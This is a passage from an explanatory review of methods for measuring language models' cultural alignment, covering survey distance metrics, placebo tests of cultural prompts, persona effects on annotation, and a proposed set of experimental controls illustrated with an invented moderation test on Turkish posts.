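| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Among the six countries in the study, the United States and Britain were closest, at 0.009, and Germany and Iran were furthest apart, at 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral was about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another when it used sampling, but nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians when it used greedy decoding. The best model also changes by column, with Qwen best in the first, Llama in the third and Mistral in the other two.

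Libovický concludes that greedy decoding underestimates alignment. That may be right, since most chatbots use sampling. But averaging many varied answers also tends to move the result toward the middle of the scale, where many national averages lie, so part of the improvement from sampling could appear even in a model that had no information about Americans.

Squared distances and comparisons of full distributions don't measure how a person's answers to different questions are related. Libovický therefore ran each questionnaire many times, treated each run as one respondent, and calculated the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions. His self-correlation distance compares these correlations with those of human respondents. The distance between two human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. It was 1.62 for Mistral with reasoning and sampling, the best result in the table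 above.

Mistral's answers were too consistent with one another. A simulated religious American would hold the opinions that go with being religious far more reliably than a real one. The method may have added to this, because the model answered all the questions in one conversation, with its earlier answers in context. Still, a low distance on single questions doesn't show that a model combines opinions as people do.

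Libovický recommends asking the model for reasoning, sampling at least 100 times and reporting several metrics. The squared distance stabilized only after about 100 samples, and comparing full distributions required several hundred, but most earlier studies used between one and ten.

Translation is another source of error. In *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), the model JEV's answers differed less between nationalities when the questions were in Arabic, mostly because of the questions' wording. Without a persona, asking in Arabic did not move its answers towards the Saudi profile. So a low score in Arabic may reflect a weak translation.

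Even a stable score may not apply to other subjects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, use "extrapolability" for the assumption that alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others. They tested this assumption, along with the stability of survey scores and the reliability of cultural prompts, and found significant limitations in the survey-based approach. Libovický says he knows of no method for checking whether the values in a model's survey answers also appear in its other writing.

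### The placebo test and related studies

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) tested cultural prompting against a placebo, as a drug trial would. Some prompts mentioned a country, or a first name, dish or word for a relative typical of one. The placebo prompts mentioned something that should make no difference, such as a favourite planet, a programming language or a house number. The study used 30 cues of each kind, in five wordings, on questions about etiquette, culture-dependent inferences, everyday ethics and science.

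For Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, irrelevant cues changed the answers about as much as cultural ones did. Only GPT-4 behaved roughly as hoped, changing its answers mainly in response to cultural cues on questions where culture matters. Mentioning a country or a dish changed as many as 15 of Llama's 50 science answers. Asked whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses, Llama said yes when the prompt mentioned someone learning the programming language Groovy and no when the language was Java.

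All four models are now old, and the conclusion was narrower than the title suggests. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their doubts to models that are easily swayed by arbitrary cues. They also report that some of the supposedly neutral datasets contain culturally sensitive questions, so researchers can't assume that a task is neutral. The test also measured only how much the answers changed, so a country's name that corrected ten answers would score the same as a house number that changed ten without correcting any.

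Other studies have looked at whether answers change in the right direction. Lee and colleagues added a country's name to GPT-4's instructions for judging hate speech, which changed 6.5% to 8% of its verdicts. But its accuracy on Singaporean labels fell slightly when the prompt named Singapore, from 74.7% to 73.3%.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the ratings of 23 open models with those of real annotators of a given gender, age, race or education. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person or as a woman moved their ratings of how offensive comments were further from that group's ratings. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were close to the average, but the female profile raised the models' ratings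 by 0.039.

On politeness, similar upward shifts brought the models' ratings closer to people's, because the models had rated the emails as too impolite. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. A prompt can therefore improve a score by correcting a general error without teaching the model anything about the group. The study covers demographic groups and English texts, so the size of the effect may differ for countries.

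Larger models seem less affected by the mere presence of a persona. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), every persona raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.1 to 12.8 points, and a professor persona helped most. The researchers think the gains came from more careful answers, not from more knowledge of Igbo culture. Personas changed the leading models' accuracy by at most 0.8 points. But stronger models do respond to demographic details. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024), which also included placebos such as zodiac signs, found that gender, race and age noticeably influenced how GPT-4o and Claude rated offensiveness and politeness.

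### A plan of controls

The table gives a test plan for survey training based on this evidence. Each control rules out a different explanation for a higher score.

| Control | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| The untrained model, with its threshold for "yes" adjusted on a few local labels | The model could already do the task and only had to flag more or fewer posts |
| A plain prompt that names the country, and one with an irrelevant detail | A sentence of instruction works as well as training, or any extra words do |
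| An adapter trained on another culture's answers | Survey training helps whichever culture the answers come from |
| An adapter trained on shuffled answers in the same format | Practice at choosing an option helps, whatever the answers are |
| The rate of unusable answers, before and after | The model judges no better, but the scoring program can read more of its answers |
| Labels from the people affected | The model only agrees better with annotators who misjudge the harm |

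To make the shuffled set, researchers should exchange Turkey's answers among questions that have the same scale. An adapter trained on this set gets as many 1s and 4s as the real one, but they no longer reflect Turkish opinions. This also tests whether an adapter flags more posts merely because its training data contained many 1s.

Success should be measured against an adjusted threshold as well as a shuffled control. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way training changes one model's reactions to personas predicts the changes in another. For two related models, patterns from one predicted the changes in the other better than shuffled patterns did, but not significantly better than a single multiplier fitted to the second model. A simple adjustment could therefore explain the apparent transfer.

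The irrelevant detail should vary too, since a single detail, such as one house number, might improve the result by chance. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes testing several irrelevant personas and reporting the worst result, which should be no worse than the result without a persona. Relevant cues should also vary. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different ways of signalling the same group lead to different results.

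Researchers should decide in advance how to score unusable answers. Schäfer and colleagues counted theirs as "not offensive" or "not polite", which hardly mattered because there were only 25. In the tests by Adilazuarda and colleagues, a fifth of the untrained Llama's answers were unusable, and with that many, the same rule could decide the outcome.

Labels from affected people matter most for posts about particular groups. In *D3CODE*, labels differed most between regions for comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. Members of a targeted group may also disagree with each other, as they do about the reclaimed slurs studied in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Researchers should therefore recruit several people from the group and publish each person's label as well as the majority label. Occhipinti and colleagues warn against replacing these people with a model given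 a demographic profile.

### Reading the results of an invented test

Suppose Turkish annotators found 300 of 1,000 posts abusive, and researchers tested six versions of a small model on the same 1,000 posts. A post counts as unflagged if the model's answer is unusable.

| Version | Unusable answers | Posts flagged | Correct flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 250 | 140 | 50.9 |
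| Prompt with a house number | 10% | 290 | 165 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming Turkey | 9% | 300 | 174 | 58.0 |
| Trained on shuffled Turkish answers | 0% | 330 | 183 | 58.1 |
| Trained on German answers | 0% | 330 | 186 | 59.0 |
| Trained on Turkish answers | 0% | 340 | 198 | 61.9 |

The score rises by 11 points from the first row to the last, but comparing only those rows would overstate the effect of Turkish values. Shuffled answers produced 7.2 of those points, probably because the model stopped giving unusable answers and flagged more posts. The real Turkish answers added the other 3.8 points and beat the German answers by 2.9.

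Whether these differences are meaningful depends on how much scores vary between training runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points and the researchers trained each version once, the standard error of a difference is 2 × √2 = 2.8 points, so a difference of 2.9 points could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each version, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and both differences look real.

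They still need not be cultural, because the Turkish answers might simply make better training material for moderation anywhere. To find out, the researchers run both adapters on German posts as well. Suppose the German adapter scores 60.2 there and the Turkish one 62.0. The average advantage of the matching adapter is then

advantage = ((61.9 − 59.0) + (60.2 − 62.0)) / 2 = 0.55

or about half a point. Unlike C-Dist, this measure is 0 when training changes nothing. The Turkish adapter is useful in this case, since it beats the prompt by 3.9 points, but the test gives little reason to think that it learned Turkish standards.

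If the two German scores were swapped, the advantage would be 2.35 points and the case for cultural learning would be much stronger. But the 198 correct flags would still be correct only according to the annotators' majority vote. Before using the model, a developer should have Kurdish annotators relabel the posts about Kurds, then check whether the model catches the abuse they see.
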